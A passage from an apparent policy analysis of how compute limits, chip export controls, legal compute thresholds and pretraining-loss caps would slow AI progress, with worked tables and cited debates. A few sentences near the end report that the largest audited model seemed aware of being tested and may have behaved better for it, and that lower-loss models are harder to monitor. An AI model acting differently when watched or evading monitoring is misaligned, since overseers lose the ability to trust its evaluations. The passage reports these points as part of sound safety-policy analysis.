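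A slowdown delays later milestones more because more of the progress towards them happens after it starts. Suppose the time horizon doubles every 7 months before the slowdown and every 14 months afterwards. A milestone that is two doublings away when the slowdown starts arrives 14 months late, and one that is five doublings away arrives 35 months late.

The forecast holds up fairly well when Whitfill and colleagues change some of its assumptions. Adding human researchers as a second input to algorithmic progress means that halving compute growth cuts time horizon growth by about 45 per cent instead of 50. Letting the returns to effective compute diminish makes the delays longer, and a time horizon of one week arrives seven years late instead of two.

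The first equation was also checked against the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, each of which has models of very different sizes built with nearly the same methods. A single slope explained about 91 per cent of the variation in time horizon within each family, though the line flattened a little at the top. This supports the link from effective compute to time horizon, but it doesn't test the second equation, which produces half or more of the delay.

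The trends don't test that equation either, because compute and the time horizon would have followed the same straight lines on a logarithmic graph if efficiency had tripled every year for reasons unrelated to compute. In that case, halving compute growth would have cut the pace by 28 per cent instead of 50. The proportional relationship therefore rests mostly on a plausible assumption about how research works rather than on the data.

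The model also assumes that labour, human or AI, does not limit research, which rules out a software intelligence explosion. Whitfill and colleagues say their forecast applies only until such an explosion begins. That restriction matters more now than it did in 2025, because METR attributes most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI assistance. The model could still be right if Anthropic's research compute grew much faster over the same period, as Tadepalli suggests. If AI labour instead caused most of the acceleration, a forecast based on compute alone was already going wrong within months of its publication.

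METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) predicted that limits on compute would slow the growth of time horizons somewhat, and that developers would partly offset the slowdown by investing more in algorithms.

### Two readings of the same evidence

People who favour limits on compute can argue that a limit slows progress in two ways, by shrinking training runs and by reducing the experiments researchers can run. The scale-dependence experiments support this argument, since they suggest that some of the most valuable methods are worth much less in small runs. Sceptics reply that researchers test most ideas in small runs and extrapolate, so a ban on very large runs would not affect most of their work. Barnett's finding that about half of a list of important innovations needed only eight modern chips supports the sceptics.

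These arguments conflict less than they seem to, because they are often about different limits. A ban on runs above a certain size hardly affects small experiments. A limit on a company's total compute forces it to divide that compute among experiments, training and serving customers. The dispute about how well researchers can manage with fewer experiments therefore matters a great deal for a limit on total compute, but little for a ban on large runs.

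Westover and Sheffield want a limit of the second kind. Their definition of capabilities research has to work even if companies relabel their activities, so they would rather count some harmless work than miss some that speeds up progress. They treat activities that need very little compute as negligible. This makes the rule easier to enforce, but if a few researchers with eight chips can find valuable methods, some of those activities may be important.

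### Chip export controls

Unlike a general freeze, export controls on chips apply to only some developers. Their effect is easiest to express as a lag, the time since the leading developers were at the restricted developer's current level.

Suppose the leaders' compute grows 4× a year and their efficiency 3×, while controls hold a rival's compute growth to 2×. The rival starts level with the leaders. After three years, the three assumptions about efficiency give these results:

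| Effect of the chip shortage | Rival's yearly efficiency growth | Leaders' advantage in effective compute | Rival's lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3× | 8× | 10 months |
| Fewer experiments | 2.1× | 23× | 15 months |
| More effort on algorithms | 4× | 3.4× | 6 months |

The rival can also copy the leaders' methods, either from what they publish or by learning from their models' outputs. This recovers some of the efficiency the rival lost by running fewer experiments, and shortens the lag from 15 months towards 10. Chip controls can't prevent such copying. But the copied methods may be less useful to a developer with smaller training runs, if their gains depend on scale.

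DeepSeek is the best-known case. Sanderson and colleagues note that it trained V3 using 2.788 million GPU-hours on Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 made for export to China. Meta used 30.84 million GPU-hours on H100s to train Llama 3.1 405B, which performed no better. The researchers conclude that hardware limits may slow progress but can't prevent all gains from better algorithms, and that governments should also pay attention to algorithmic research.

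The elevenfold difference is weaker evidence about export controls than it looks. Llama 3.1 came out about five months before V3, and if efficiency grows 3× a year, it should grow only 1.6× in that time. V3 also uses mixture-of-experts, which may improve efficiency 7×. Meta could have used it too but didn't. Much of the difference may therefore come from Meta's choice of design rather than from anything DeepSeek learned from the chip shortage. Sanderson and colleagues add that some people doubt DeepSeek's figures.

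V3 also shows only what DeepSeek did with restricted chips, not what it would have done with more. DeepSeek may have worked harder on efficiency because it was short of chips, which fits the last row of the table. But its chief executive said that money had never been a problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem", which suggests that DeepSeek could not easily replace chips with ideas.

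Controls surely can't stop all progress, but hardly anyone expected them to. A government deciding whether controls are worth having needs to know whether the lag is closer to 6 months or 15. It can't learn that from a single model trained with fewer chips, however impressive the model is.

### Compute thresholds in law

Several laws use training compute to decide which models need extra oversight. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes laws in California, New York and Illinois that cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, according to 机器之心. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that how California implements SB 53 will affect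 AI governance elsewhere.

These thresholds are set in physical operations, so as algorithms improve, developers can train more capable models while staying just below them. The table shows the size of this effect over three years for a threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

| Yearly growth in efficiency | A 10²⁶ run in three years is worth, with today's methods | Line that would hold capability constant |
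|---|---|---|
| 3× | 2.7 × 10²⁷ | 3.7 × 10²⁴ |
| 6× | 2.2 × 10²⁸ | 4.6 × 10²³ |
| 10× | 10²⁹ | 10²³ |

The split affects how many models exceed a training compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Suppose twenty developers each train a model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, and a year later each trains one with 12 times as much effective compute. All twenty new models exceed the threshold if the gain came from 4 times as much compute and 3 times better algorithms, but none do if it came entirely from better algorithms.

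The models are equally capable in both cases, but the law covers them in only one. A regulator who sees few models above the law's threshold therefore can't conclude that few models are powerful.

The second case resembles what Anthropic disclosed about its 2026 models, most of which took fewer than 10²⁶ operations. 机器之心 reports Kaplan's view that a developer might stay at the frontier without any single run exceeding 10²⁶, even with no limit on its research. Since June 2026, Anthropic has asked for a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers. That tenfold cut from 10²⁶ offsets one year of progress if efficiency grows 10× a year, or about two years if it grows 3× a year.

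A lower compute threshold covers more developers as chips get cheaper. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, objected to a draft federal bill by Anthropic that sets its threshold at 10²⁵ operations. He thinks it would eventually cover far smaller startups, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). At the rental price used earlier, 10²⁵ operations cost about $14 million. If operations per dollar grow 1.35× a year, they will cost about $3 million in five years, which many startups could afford.

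Whether a compute threshold should rise or fall over time depends on what it is meant to hold constant. To keep it at the same level of capability, regulators have to lower it as algorithms improve, but to keep the number of regulated developers constant, they usually have to raise it as compute gets cheaper. The AI Act lets the European Commission change its threshold in response to better algorithms or hardware, but these can require changes in opposite directions. Lawmakers have to decide whether to regulate a fixed level of danger or the leading developers at any given time.

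When a compute threshold targets a fixed level of danger, the relevant efficiency trend is catch-up, because later developers could reach that level while staying below the threshold. Catch-up is the fall in the compute needed to match an existing capability. It can be much faster than progress at the frontier, so a threshold lowered to keep pace with it might soon cover university laboratories.

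### Limits on pretraining loss

In November 2026 Pachocki proposed that developers agree on common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Developers would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a stated milestone, such as having a successor to today's methods of monitoring a model's written reasoning.

A limit on loss has an advantage over a limit on compute. Loss depends on the product of pretraining compute and algorithmic efficiency, so a developer with better algorithms reaches the limit with fewer chips but can't use those algorithms to get past it. Mowshowitz quotes a comment that loss is a better basis for pacing than compute because so much recent acceleration comes from efficiency.

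But developers can also improve a model after pretraining. Suppose capability rises 12 points a year, 8 from pretraining and 4 from reinforcement learning, and a limit stops the pretraining gains. If reinforcement learning continues as before, a third of the original pace remains. If developers move chips and researchers into reinforcement learning and double its gains, two thirds remain. If reinforcement learning depends on ever better base models, its gains might fall to 2 points, leaving only a sixth. This is the same problem as with frozen compute, with pretraining in place of compute and reinforcement learning in place of algorithms.

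Kaplan expects developers to respond to a limit on one factor by relying more on others. He points out that a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. He also thinks this substitution could make models less safe. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports the company's evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents.

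Kaplan's other evidence comes from four models that went through post-training together. Automated audits scored them for misaligned behaviour, and the scores improved from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2, the largest (lower is better). Kaplan calls this preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the most aware of being tested and may have behaved better because of it. Four models from one company also provide little evidence about the case that worries him, in which a developer pushes reinforcement learning harder on a fixed base model.

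Better pretraining also carries a risk. OpenAI has found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan accepts this but hopes that better pretrained models will also be better monitors.

Loss is also easy to manipulate. A developer could change how it ends pretraining, or train on a slightly different objective, and get a worse loss without a worse final product. Customers don't pay for low loss, so the developer would lose little business. To make a model look worse on capability tests, the developer would have to sell a worse product or lie.

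Comparisons between companies also need care. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. OpenAI staff replied that this is easy to adjust for, which seems right if everyone also uses the same test data.

A harder problem is that effective compute could jump when the limit ends. Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Davidmanheim, objects that developers would keep making algorithmic progress while the models they train were limited. Lorica notes that they could use the time to find better training methods. If compute and efficiency kept growing 4× and 3× a year during a two-year limit, a developer could increase effective compute 144-fold in its first run afterwards. OpenAI's sudden improvement in 2026 may have been such a jump, if gw is right that two years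 of research had accumulated. Stein-Perlman prefers caps on compute, which would also slow the research.

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add measures of capability after training, of models' ability to evade monitoring, and of how much AI speeds up AI research. Under this scheme, developers can still shift between methods, but fewer of the gains go unmeasured.

### Uses that need no causal claim

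A regulator that is only deciding what to investigate can use these measurements without knowing what causes what. For example, the break that Cotra and Denain found in OpenAI's loss is a good reason to ask the company what changed, whether the cause was chips, data or algorithms. Anthropic proposes that developers publish how much of their research AI performs, how they allocate compute, and how well people oversee AI agents. Changes in any of these are worth knowing about even if nobody yet knows how much each contributes to progress.

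Regulators who monitor the factors separately can also see when a rule is going out of date. If capability scores keep rising while training compute stays flat, a compute threshold is missing a growing share of the models it was meant to cover, and regulators can tell that the threshold needs to change without knowing why efficiency is growing.

Reporting triggers work in a similar way. A trigger only has to correlate with whether a model deserves a closer look, and a regulator can combine several. Suppose OpenAI had to report any model with a loss below 0.90 or a score above 140 on Anthropic's index. The loss test would have caught GPT-4.5 but missed o1 and o3, while the score test would have done the reverse. Using both would have caught all three, and the regulator wouldn't have needed a theory of how pretraining and reinforcement learning interact.

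This works as long as reporting places little burden on developers. If crossing a threshold also delayed a release by three months, developers would have a reason to stay just below it, and the regulator would again have to predict how they would substitute one factor for another.
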